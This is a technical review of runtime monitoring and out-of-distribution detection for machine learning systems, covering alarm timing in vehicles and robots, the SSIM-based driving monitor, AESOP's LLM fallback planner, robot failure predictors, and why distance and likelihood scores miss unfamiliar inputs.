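*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people in 11 countries who work with machine learning. About three-quarters monitored their systems in production. Only 34% of the participants, about 31 people, answered an open question about the difficulties. The most common theme, at 40%, was the extra work and cost of monitoring, which included alert fatigue caused by false alarms. The second, at 31%, was the difficulty of setting up monitors, including choosing alert thresholds. One participant listed "noisy alerts", accurate drift detection and dashboards that show too much as problems. Because the themes are broad and few people answered the question, the survey doesn't establish how common alert fatigue is.

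Thresholds were hardest to set for specialised applications, where participants often found no suitable tool and wrote their own scripts or checked outputs by hand. About 40% of participants needed at least three days to identify and fix a problem, and some needed more than a week.

Earlier interviews had raised similar complaints. Shergadwala and colleagues spoke to 13 practitioners, who called drift detection unreliable and wanted meaningful alerts that would not overwhelm them. Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 machine learning engineers and found that tracking data quality and investigating the resulting alerts was one of their main challenges in keeping a model running.

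## Do these alarms warn robots and vehicles in time?

An alarm helps a moving vehicle only if it comes early enough to act on. Suppose something unfamiliar appears ahead of a car travelling at speed v. The detector takes t₁ seconds to raise an alarm, the system takes t₂ seconds to choose a response, and the car then brakes at a constant rate a. From the moment the object appears, the car travels

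$$v\,(t_1+t_2)+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it stops. At 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres per hour) and with firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, the second term is 14 metres. Every second of delay adds another 14. Two systems from 2024 show what it takes to get from a store of past cases to an action within such limits.

### A driving monitor with 141 stored images

Yang and colleagues built their monitor for the braking system that hit the bicycle. Unlike most detectors, it compares the images themselves and not their embeddings. Its distance comes from the structural similarity index, which engineers first used to measure how badly an image had degraded. For matching small patches x and y of two images, the index is

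$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² its variance and σ_xy the covariance of the two patches. The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the ratio stable when a patch is very dark or uniform. Identical patches score 1, and the score for a whole image combines the scores of its patches.

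Suppose a stored patch has two pixels with brightness 1 and 3. In stronger light, the same patch might have values of 2 and 6, while a different object might have values of 3 and 1. The different object is closer to the stored patch by Euclidean distance, at 2.8 versus 3.2 for the brighter copy. The index, without its constants, is 0.64 for the brighter copy and −1 for the different object, so it ranks the brighter copy as more similar, as a driver would want.

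To choose which frames to store, the monitor works as follows:

1. Pick a training frame at random and store it. Set aside every frame within a distance d of it.
2. Repeat with the frames that remain until none are left.
3. Try exchanging a stored frame for one outside the store. Keep the exchange if it lowers the total distance from all the training frames to their nearest stored frames.
4. Start again from a different random frame several times, and keep the best set.

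This reduced about 2,000 frames to 141 in about ten minutes. The exchanges reduce the total distance between frames and their nearest stored neighbours, whereas PatchCore is designed to reduce the largest such distance. The exchanges can therefore leave a rare frame more than d from its nearest stored neighbour.

Yang and colleagues use a version of the index that obeys the triangle inequality, which lets the monitor skip some comparisons. If a new frame is 0.1 from stored frame A, and A is 0.5 from stored frame B, the new frame must be at least 0.4 from B. A is closer, so the monitor never compares the new frame with B.

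The distance to the nearest stored frame becomes a conformal p-value, and the monitor then combines the p-values of the last few frames. Fisher's method would be a poor choice because consecutive frames are nearly copies of each other. Six such frames with a p-value of 0.1 each hold little more evidence than one, but Fisher's method counts them as six independent pieces of evidence and returns 0.006. The monitor uses the harmonic mean p-value instead:

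$$p_{\mathrm{HM}}=\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}1/p_i}$$

For the six copies, the harmonic mean is 0.1. A few very strange frames still lower it sharply, because a small p makes 1/p large. The p-values 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 have an ordinary average of 0.34 but a harmonic mean of 0.024.

An alarm sounds when the harmonic mean falls below a cut-off set slightly stricter than the intended false alarm rate. Some patterns of dependence between frames can push the actual false alarm rate above that target. In ten random splits of the familiar drives, however, the average share of windows with false alarms stayed within it.

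### Rain, painted lines and reflections

The training drives had light rain at most. Yang and colleagues simulated 100 test drives. Conditions in 26 of them were similar to those in training, and in the rest the rain grew heavy. The monitor detected every heavy-rain drive after a short delay and raised no false alarms. It also detected every drive with fog, snow or falling darkness. In snow it was slower than a detector based on an autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds its input), because it needs a full window of frames before it can raise an alarm.

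Twenty-six familiar drives without a false alarm are weak evidence of a low false alarm rate. A monitor that gave a false alarm on one drive in ten would still have about a 6% chance of giving none in 26 drives. The training drives lasted about six seconds on average, so if the test drives were similar, the 26 familiar ones total less than three minutes.

In another simulation, an attacker painted lines on the road to mislead a self-driving car at a corner. The car crashed in 64 of 105 runs. The monitor flagged all 105 runs, and its alarms came about 60 frames before the crashes. At the braking data's rate of 20 frames per second, that is three seconds, enough time for a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour to stop.

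The hardest test used a small racing car with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The car's controller had learned to drive in simulation. On a real track, shiny walls reflected some of the beams away, so the readings showed open space where there was a wall. The car crashed in 55 of 236 runs. With the best settings, the monitor flagged 75% of the crashes about 14 steps ahead, with a false alarm rate of about 18%. At 20 steps per second, 14 steps would be 0.7 seconds.

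The settings explain much of this. The monitor used windows of 20 scans and a target of 0.05% false alarms per window. A run of average length contains about 390 overlapping windows, so even a monitor that met its target could raise false alarms in up to a fifth of familiar runs. The strict target also delays alarms. With 4,000 calibration scans, no p-value can be lower than about 1/4,000. If the window is full of ordinary scans when the reflections begin, about ten extremely strange scans must arrive before the harmonic mean of its p-values falls to 0.0005.

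Some of the false alarms may also have correctly flagged novel scans. Nobody had labelled which scans contained reflections, so the test counted an alarm as false whenever the car didn't crash.

### A fast check and a slow one

The driving monitor raises an alarm and leaves the response to someone else. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built a system called AESOP that also chooses the response:

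1. Before deployment, an object detector lists what each past camera image shows. A language model converts the list, together with a description of the robot and its task, into an embedding for the store.
2. In use, AESOP does the same with each new image and measures the cosine similarity between the new embedding and the stored ones. The simplest version uses only the closest match, but the main experiments used the five closest.
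3. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the stored cases' own scores, with each case left out of the store while AESOP scores it.
4. If a new image scores higher, a larger language model reads the description of the scene. It decides whether the robot should carry on or take one of several fallbacks, such as landing in a nearby field.

Object detection and embedding together could run almost 19 times a second on a small computer of the kind drones carry. The larger model takes seconds to respond, so the robot needs something safe to do in the meantime.

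AESOP's planner provides this. At every step it computes a path to the goal and a path to each available fallback. All the paths start with the same move, so the robot can step towards the goal and still reach any fallback in the current plan. The fallback paths also stay together for K further steps, where K is the maximum number of steps the language model may take to answer. After an alarm the robot follows this shared stretch, which usually means slowing down, and heads for the chosen fallback when the answer arrives. Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot will reach that fallback if the answer comes within K steps. The proof requires each fallback to be somewhere the robot can remain indefinitely, such as on the ground.

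A dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment in each of 500 simulated drone flights. AESOP reached the language model's chosen fallback in 100% of them. A planner that kept fallback paths open but ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23%, and one that looked for a path only after the model answered succeeded in 15%.

The simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds. When Sinha and colleagues timed real queries over the internet, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 43 metres while waiting for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 260 while waiting for GPT-4. The planner can allow for a longer wait, but it then has to find fallback paths that stay together for longer, and the robot has to move more cautiously.

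The slower model, GPT-4, was also more accurate. In a test with written descriptions of what an air taxi might encounter, it called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones, compared with 82% and 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models are now old, but the trade-off between speed and accuracy remains.

The whole system worked on a real drone in the few situations tested. The drone had to land on a red box. When another drone was already on it, the drone diverted to a blue box, and when both boxes were occupied, it went to a holding zone and hovered. A keyboard on the ground, which the drone had never seen before, set off the alarm, and the language model correctly let the drone continue landing.

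### New roads set off the alarm

Sinha and colleagues also tested what the store should contain, using written scenes for a warehouse robot, a driverless taxi and an air taxi. Accuracy rose steadily as the store covered a larger share of the normal objects and situations. Adding more observations at random helped less and less as the store grew. This agrees with the PatchCore results on small but varied stores. Variety matters most when normal and abnormal scenes are alike, as with the air taxi, where "flying bird" was normal but "a swarming flock of birds" was not.

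They then used a driving simulator. In the abnormal scenes, a billboard showed a picture of a stop sign, or a truck carried traffic lights that were switched off. Either can make a car stop where there is no real signal. The normal scenes contained real stop signs and working lights. In the last two columns of the table, the store held only frames from routes that never passed the abnormal objects.

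| Detector | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Anomalies caught, new routes | False alarms, new routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language embeddings (Mistral) | 95% | 5% | 96% | 19% |
| Image embeddings (CLIP) | 86% | 5% | 99% | 57% |
| GPT-4V, reasoning step by step | 89% | 10% | – | – |
| Mahalanobis distance | 40% | 13% | – | – |

In the main test, the store contained ordinary frames from the same roads where the billboard or truck later appeared, so the strange object was nearly the only new thing in view. When the roads were also new, as they are for a car that leaves its usual routes, the image-based detector flagged more than half of the harmless frames, because CLIP embeddings record what a place looks like as well as what is in it.

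Language embeddings coped better, since a list of objects omits the colour of the buildings. Mistral's false alarms still nearly quadrupled in new surroundings, although Sinha and colleagues describe these detectors as unaffected by them. The experimenters also corrected the object lists by hand, an advantage no real car has. With uncorrected lists, Mistral's average accuracy was only about 70%. The object detector had learned from real photographs and often described a simulated stop sign as "an image of a stop sign", which is what the billboard shows.

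### Robots that succeed in unfamiliar situations

AESOP needs its second stage because many unfamiliar situations are harmless. The same is true for robot arms, whose newest controllers are meant to handle new objects and instructions. An alarm triggered by anything new would go off during the tasks these controllers are meant to handle. Recent monitors are therefore designed to predict failure, and they use novelty as one clue or not at all.

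*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor called FIPER that looks for two warning signs together. One is unfamiliar camera input, which FIPER measures with two small networks. The first network has fixed random weights, and the second was trained on successful runs to copy the first one's outputs. The second network copies poorly on inputs unlike those runs, so the difference between the two outputs measures how unfamiliar the input is.

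The other sign is uncertainty about what to do next. These controllers generate movements partly at random, so FIPER draws a batch of possible movements and measures their entropy, or disorder. Variance would be misleading because a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right may produce two very different groups of good movements, which have high variance. Their entropy is still low if each group is tight, whereas scattered movements have high entropy.

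FIPER adds up each score over a short sliding window and sets the thresholds from 10 to 50 successful runs. The table shows averages over five tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding a rope into a pretzel. The last column shows when the alarm came on failed runs, as a share of the maximum allowed run time.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
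| Both scores are high | Set separately for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores are high | Conformal, for the whole run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score is high | Conformal, for the whole run | 98% | 82% | 8% |

Requiring both signs prevents many needless alarms but delays the useful ones. Römer and colleagues suggest raising an alarm on either sign where a failure could injure someone. Their conformal threshold is designed to flag at most 1% to 10% of successful runs, depending on the setting, but that guarantee holds only under familiar conditions. The tests included blocks of new sizes and other changes, which probably explains why it flagged 16%. The most accurate version, in the first row, has no such guarantee.

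FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 0.78, which is the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successful runs it did not flag. A detector that measured the distance to clusters of past embeddings scored 0.61 and flagged about 76% of successful runs. In a task where a robot had to push a chair to a new position, the cluster detector raised its alarms at the start and did no better than chance, while FIPER scored 0.96.

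Clusters summarize past cases crudely, however, and other distances work better. *SAFE* (2025) compares several distances on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. On tasks the detectors had not seen, distance to clusters had an AUROC of 0.58, while average cosine distance to the nearest stored embeddings had an AUROC of 0.74. The second detector stored both successful and failed runs, and its score was the distance to the successes minus the distance to the failures.

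The paper's own method trains a small network on the same embeddings to recognise failure. On familiar tasks it scored 0.81 to 0.82, almost the same as cosine distance at 0.81. On new tasks its two versions scored 0.77 and 0.78. Most of the gain over cosine distance on new tasks came from one of the four sets of simulated tasks, where the better version scored 0.85 against 0.71. On the other three sets, the learned score led by only about one point on average. On a real robot arm, nearest-neighbour distance came a close second.

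The threshold in *SAFE* changes during the run. At each moment, it equals the average score of past successful runs at that point plus a margin. The margin is wide enough that a chosen share of those runs, say 90%, stay below the threshold from start to finish. This limits how many successful runs raise a false alarm, whereas the driving monitor's guarantee applies to each window separately.

The limit fails when conditions change, because successful runs in a cluttered kitchen may score higher than those on a tidy bench. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) address this in *SAFECAST* by collecting more varied runs. They add distracting objects to the scene or reword the instruction, let the robot try again, and use these runs both to train the failure detector and to set its limit.

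Rajaprakash and colleagues mainly use the F1 score, which is high when a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are right. On a real arm with one controller, the extra runs raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54, averaged over a wide range of thresholds. With another controller, they raised it from 0.75 to 0.81. More than half of the test runs failed, so an alarm that always sounded would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, which is better than the improved detector with the first controller and slightly worse with the second. The researchers don't compare their method with plain distance to past cases, and they acknowledge that varied calibration runs don't restore the guarantee under arbitrary changes.

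The monitors in Agia (2026), *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, check whether a robot's behaviour is consistent from one moment to the next and whether the task is progressing, without measuring novelty. When Römer and colleagues tested such a consistency check, its accuracy was 0.68 and its alarms came 42% of the way through the longest allowed run, later than FIPER's.

### Good rankings and late alarms

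A detector with a high AUROC can still raise its alarm too late. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) measured both AUROC and detection delay on a simulated spacecraft landing on the moon. A fault began at step 166 of 500, leaving 334 steps to detect it. The nine kinds of fault included noisy sensors, a stuck engine control and a slow change in how the craft responded to its engines.

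The table gives averages over the nine faults for five of the eight detectors. The false alarm column shows the share of normal moments above a threshold set low enough to catch 95% of the faulty ones. The delay column uses each detector's own threshold instead, and counts a missed fault as a delay of 334 steps.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
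| Error in predicting the next state | 0.87 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics of recent readings | 0.84 | 38% | 49 |
| Density around stored states | 0.73 | 61% | 163 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.65 | 74% | 109 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.50 | 81% | 146 |

The detector that best ranked faulty flights above normal ones was the slowest of the eight to raise an alarm. It predicts where the craft should be after each engine command and scores the error. Its threshold was the highest score on a set of normal flights, so a faulty flight could score well above normal flights at the same moment without triggering an alarm. When a fault exaggerated every movement of the craft, this detector had an AUROC of 0.93 and took 297 steps to raise an alarm, while the detector based on recent readings had an AUROC of 0.90 and took 27 steps. A lower threshold would have made the first detector faster but caused more false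 alarms.

A short delay can be just as misleading, because a detector that goes off often will sometimes go off soon after a fault by chance. For a fault that affected only one engine command, the cumulative sum raised the earliest alarms, after 146 steps on average. Its AUROC for that fault was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, so the early alarms are little evidence that it detected the fault.

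Some faults produce almost no difference that a comparison with past states could detect. In one test, readings arrived up to ten steps late, so each was a normal reading from a moment earlier, and the best detector scored only 0.70.

Mittag and colleagues also show how timing can inflate a result. One detector, which measures how quickly similar flight paths drift apart, had an AUROC of 0.90 when they compared scores after the fault with scores before it. The same comparison gave 0.81 on flights with no fault, because the score rises towards the end of any flight. When they compared faulty and normal flights at the same step, the AUROC fell to 0.54. Published results for robots should be checked in the same way, since most tasks look different at the end than at the beginning.

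### Stop, slow down, hand over or continue

The right response to an alarm depends on what the machine can safely do. A robot arm can often stop, and *SAFE* assumes that an alarm either ends the task or brings in a person. A drone needs somewhere to land or hover, and a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger. AESOP's guarantee therefore holds only if engineers have identified suitable fallbacks in advance and at least one is within reach when the flight begins.

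Slowing down gives the system more time, but at city speeds the car soon comes to a full stop. The car in the opening example stops two seconds after it starts to brake hard, before GPT-3.5 Turbo would have answered. Gentler braking keeps the car moving for longer but uses more road. If every alarm made the car brake, a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary frames would make driving impossible, because at ten frames a second there would be an alarm about every two seconds. On the road, a system like AESOP needs a threshold that flags far fewer ordinary frames, or a rule that several frames must agree, and both delay the alarm.

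Handing control to a person takes even longer. Yang and colleagues designed their monitor to help by marking the parts of the image that differ most from the nearest stored frame. In the bicycle test, it highlighted the rider. They suggest a driver could use the marked image to decide whether to take control. A driver might be able to do that in the three seconds before the painted-line crashes, but is unlikely to in the fraction of a second that the LiDAR alarms may have left. The image is probably more useful to engineers afterwards, because it shows what the training data lacked.

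The system also needs a rule for what to do when no answer comes. Sinha and colleagues leave choosing a fallback automatically when time runs out to future work. Without such a rule, their proof would not cover a drone that lost its internet connection at the wrong moment.

Continuing is the right choice for the keyboard on the ground, and stopping to think about every keyboard would be wasteful. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the system could learn from the slow model's judgments, so that a harmless novelty sets off the alarm only once. But GPT-4 dismissed 11% of the dangerous anomalies in the air-taxi test. If the system stored those as familiar, it might raise no alarm the next time they appeared.

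## Why can an unfamiliar input look familiar, and a harmless one look strange?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on the aeroplane, cat and truck categories of CIFAR-10. It classified new images from those categories with 95% accuracy. They then tested it on pictures of dogs, measuring the Mahalanobis distance from each dog's embedding to the stored ones. This distance distinguished dogs from the trained categories with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

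A network can use fur, ears and legs to separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks. Dogs have these too, and training did not reward the network for encoding the differences between dogs and cats. The dogs' embeddings were therefore among the cats' embeddings.

Li and colleagues argue that this problem affects the whole approach. Distance in a classifier's embeddings measures whether an input produces unusual features, not whether it comes from a different source. These differ whenever a new kind of thing shares the features that the classifier uses to tell the old kinds apart. If the embeddings of new and old inputs overlap completely, no distance formula can distinguish them.

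Training on only three categories is an extreme case, so they also tested networks trained on all of ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier on labeled embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar images to tell the two apart. It still made errors on new images. With the largest network they tried, a version of DINOv2, its AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect 1.0 on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from outside ImageNet's thousand categories.

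Other detectors using the same embeddings could avoid some of this shortfall, although Li and colleagues treat it as unavoidable. A linear classifier can only draw one flat boundary. If familiar embeddings lie near 0 and unfamiliar ones near −3 and 3, no single boundary separates them, but distance from 0 does. Still, the linear classifier was trained on examples of what it had to detect, which a real detector doesn't have, and it beat the best of six standard detectors on every network.

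Using the network's confidence instead of distance does not solve the problem, because confidence is computed from the same embedding. Confidence also drops on harmless inputs, such as the many ImageNet photographs that show objects from several categories and so make the network unsure of the label. Confidence-based scores separated these familiar photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

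A network can even miss inputs that look nothing like its training data. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) reports a miss rate of 53% for handwritten digits with a classifier trained only on medical images. (Miss rates in this section are measured at a 5% false-alarm rate.) If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help predict the disease. The paper proves that a network which keeps only the information it needs to predict its labels will discard such shared information entirely. Real networks keep more than that, so they usually lose only part of it.

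### Differences lost among irrelevant numbers

Even when an embedding captures how an unfamiliar input differs, the distance can hide the difference. Suppose each number in a familiar input's embedding varies independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An unfamiliar input's embedding follows the same pattern except in one number, which centres on 5. That number alone would identify the input as unfamiliar almost every time. But the squared distance from the average adds up the squares of all the numbers, so random variation in the others accumulates and can obscure the one that differs.

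| Numbers in the embedding | Average squared distance, familiar | Standard deviation, familiar | Average squared distance, unfamiliar | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 100 | 14 | 125 | 0.87 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 64 | 2,073 | 0.61 |

The unfamiliar input is always 25 further out on average, but with 2,048 numbers that is less than half a standard deviation.

Li and colleagues measured how much this harms detection on real embeddings. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to familiar and unfamiliar images together. They then kept the best-performing number of these directions, between 32 and 256. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average.

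However, they needed the unfamiliar images to choose the directions. On one network, the directions that helped detect images from ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at finding textures and the wildlife photographs of iNaturalist. An engineer therefore can't tell which directions to keep without knowing what kinds of unfamiliar input the detector will receive.

Irrelevant directions also make harmless inputs look strange. For example, the image-based driving detector's false alarm rate rose from 5% to 57% on new routes.

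In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a similar gap using 77 measurements of how a network responds when parts of it are switched off. In 19 tests on images, documents and text, a linear classifier trained with labelled unfamiliar examples separated them from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector built from familiar examples alone closed the gap. In one hard case, online discussions of Mac hardware, the linear classifier scored 0.88 and the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

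Some apparent failures are mistakes in the test. Balachandran found that a detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on office memos, far worse than guessing. The test counted memos as unfamiliar, but the network had trained on memos and the reference store contained them. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911.

### When every stored case is about equally far away

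In the example above, the distance between two random familiar inputs typically varies by about 23% of its average when embeddings have 10 numbers, and by 1.6% when they have 2,048. In 1999 Kevin Beyer and colleagues proved a general version of this. If d_min and d_max are the distances from a new point to the nearest and farthest stored points, then under broad conditions

$$\frac{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}{d_{\min}}\to 0$$

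as the number of dimensions grows.

*How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2024) gives an example with 50,000 points spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube needs a volume of 10/50,000, or 0.0002, to contain ten of them on average. In two dimensions its sides are 0.014 long. In 2,048 dimensions they are 0.0002^(1/2048), or about 0.996, so the search for ten neighbours spans almost the full width of the space in every dimension.

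Real embeddings are less extreme, because many of their numbers rise and fall together and the points fill only a small part of the space. Otherwise nearest-neighbour search would hardly work at all. But the effect may be strong enough to matter, and Ghosal and colleagues propose a remedy called subspace nearest neighbour, which changes how the network learns:

1. For each training image and each class, multiply every number in the embedding by the weight that the class gives it.
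2. Add up only the largest of these products, for example the top quarter, to get the score for that class.
3. Train the network on these scores in the usual way.
4. In use, run an ordinary nearest-neighbour search on the new network's embeddings.

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar source, the average miss rate fell from 47.21% to 31.25%, and the network classified familiar images as accurately as before. In a harder test, with CIFAR-10 as familiar and CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar, the miss rate fell from 58.34% to 50.10%.

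The miss rate depends on which numbers are kept. On CIFAR-100, it was 42.21% after training with a random quarter of the numbers and 63.96% after training with the least relevant quarter. Keeping only a twentieth worked less well than keeping a quarter, because it discarded information the detector needs. The benefit was smaller with Mahalanobis distance as the score, where the miss rate on CIFAR-100 fell only from 56.93% to 55.05%.

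"Relevant" here means relevant to the familiar classes, so the method reduces noise but does not train the network to tell a dog from a cat. *CORE* (2026) also splits each embedding into parts. It scores the part that determines the classifier's confidence separately from the remainder, then adds the two scores. Its average AUROC over five combinations of network and dataset was 0.849, the highest of the methods compared, though it came first in only three of the five.

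### Missing features instead of new ones

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that an unfamiliar object gets a high novelty score mainly because it activates few of the network's known features, not because the network has detected anything new. A trained network contains features that become active when a known pattern, such as a wheel or an ear, is present, but it has none for patterns that its training did not require.

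They tested this mostly on the highest raw score the classifier gives any class. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 categories, images from those categories strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with about six for images from the other four categories.

They then checked whether the missing activity related to the object or its background. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and compared each photograph with a copy with the object blurred. If a feature became less active in the copy, it must have been responding to the object. In 857 photographs of unfamiliar objects, low activity in these features explained nearly all the variation in the unfamiliarity score.

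If the hypothesis is right, hiding part of a familiar object should make it look unfamiliar. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the familiar objects, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54. A car half hidden behind a lorry could cause a false alarm for the same reason.

The hypothesis also predicts that a detector can make the dangerous mistake of missing an unfamiliar object when a familiar one is in the same image. If a bicycle appears beside a parked car, for example, the car activates all the usual features, so the image as a whole looks familiar. Dietterich and Guyer did not test this case, but they suggest finding the objects in an image first and scoring each one separately. PatchCore's patch-by-patch comparison should also help, because it scores each part of the image separately.

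Their third prediction was that training on extra categories would help, because the network would learn more features that an unfamiliar object could fail to activate. They chose ten CIFAR-100 categories as familiar and ten as unfamiliar. Adding the remaining 80 to the training raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.588 with the same extra training. One reason may be that images with few active features tend to have short embeddings, which plain Mahalanobis distance often wrongly scores as familiar. Dietterich and Guyer did not try scaling the embeddings to equal length, which might have narrowed the gap.

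They compare these networks to kittens that, in a 1970 experiment, grew up seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines and were later almost blind to lines in the other direction. All of these failures are accidental, and an unfamiliar input may be even harder to detect when someone deliberately disguises it.

### Why modelling the inputs directly doesn't solve it

If the problem comes from a classifier's narrow features, one alternative is to use a generative model instead. It can learn how likely each possible image is, and a detector can then flag the unlikely ones. Christopher Bishop proposed this approach in 1994 with a less powerful model.

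In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a model that computes the exact likelihood of an image, on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464, while photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so Glow gave the house numbers a higher likelihood by an average of about 3,300 bits per image.

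Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result, and averaging five copies of Glow did not change it. Images of a single colour scored best, at 0.589.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the spread of the data. Images of house numbers have about the same average colour values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they "sit inside" the familiar data. Suppose a familiar image is 3,072 independent, normally distributed numbers with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Leaving out a constant, the logarithm of its density is minus half the sum of the squares of those numbers, which averages −1,536. For unfamiliar images with the same average but a standard deviation of 0.5, the same formula averages −384, so they look much more likely than the familiar ones.

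The most likely image in this example has 0 for every number, yet the familiar source would almost never produce it. The length of a familiar image, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, is almost always close to 55, while the length of this image is 0. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests whether an input's likelihood is typical of familiar data, so a likelihood that is too high also raises an alarm. The test caught several of the kinds of image that plain likelihood had missed.

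Li and colleagues object that what counts as typical depends on what one measures. The image of zeros has a very unusual length, but its average value is 0, as expected of a familiar image. They also tested newer models, including a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. It could often restore noisy pictures of textures, which it had never trained on, so its error was of little use for detecting them.

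They also give a more basic argument. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar depend on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{unfamiliar})}{p(x\mid\text{familiar})}$$

and a model of familiar data supplies only the denominator. In their example, each input is one number. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If a detector uses the correct model of the familiar data, its score grows with distance from 0, and the AUROC works out at 0.86. If the model is wrong and puts the centre far to the left, the score simply grows with x, and the AUROC rises to 0.92.

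That doesn't make wrong models better in general. If the unfamiliar inputs centred on −2 instead, the wrong model would score 0.08 and the correct one would still score 0.86. The best score depends on the unfamiliar inputs, which is also why the useful directions in an embedding differed between collections.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as harmful

An engineer may care more about whether the network's answer is wrong than whether the input is unfamiliar. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) call an input "out-of-model-scope" if the network gets it wrong, and argue that researchers should judge monitors by how well they catch such inputs.

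In one example, a network had 93.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% when the images were made twice as bright, and to 37.9% when they were made four times as bright. There is no obvious brightness at which the images become unfamiliar, but it is easy to check which answers are wrong.

If a perfect detector of brightened images were given 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 that are twice as bright, it would reject all the brightened ones, including the 8,040 that the network would classify correctly. It would also accept the 630 ordinary images that the network gets wrong, which are about a quarter of the network's errors on the 20,000 images.

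Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect detectors of unfamiliar images in 54 tests. In 18 of these, the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, so the network always misclassified them. The perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of these 18 tests, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share in the tests with altered images.

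These percentages depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If the network with 93.7% accuracy receives 10,000 images and 100 show new kinds of object, it makes about 624 errors on familiar images and 100 on new ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch only 14% of the errors.

Guérin and colleagues also found that the best monitor for detecting unfamiliar images was not always the best for detecting errors. They tested a simple improvement on a monitor that draws boxes around the stored embeddings and raises an alarm for anything outside them. They left out of the store any training image that the network misclassifies, since these images tend to lie at the edges and stretch the boxes. This raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

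Work on aircraft that land by camera has taken up the idea. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) repeats the point that unfamiliarity is at best a rough guide to error. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the features the network's estimate depends on are active, and discarding the estimate if they are not. This check would deliberately do what Dietterich and Guyer think detectors already do, which is respond to the absence of familiar features.

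Unfamiliarity still matters in its own right. A network's errors on labelled test images reveal little about how it will handle inputs that nobody thought to test. Guérin and colleagues themselves recommend including unfamiliar inputs when testing how well monitors catch errors.

### Richer features and extra examples

Large pretrained networks learn from far more varied data than a single task provides, so they keep many features that a narrow classifier discards. Yang and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour search with DINOv2 embeddings on collections that each covered one domain, such as medical or satellite images. The search missed 0.9% of images from other domains but 79.7% of new classes within the same domain, because general-purpose features capture few fine differences, such as those between two diseases.

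Training a pretrained network further on the task did not make it good at detecting both new classes and images from other domains. One such network missed 61.8% of new classes in the same domain and 38.9% of images from other domains. Yang and colleagues therefore use two sets of embeddings. A nearest-neighbour search with the original pretrained network first rejects images from other domains, with a threshold that accepts 99% of the training images. A second detector then checks for new classes using a network trained on the task.

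Li and colleagues agree that varied pretraining generally helps, but found that the remaining errors shrink slowly as networks grow. The mislabelled ImageNet photographs described earlier are further evidence of this, since even the largest networks failed on them.

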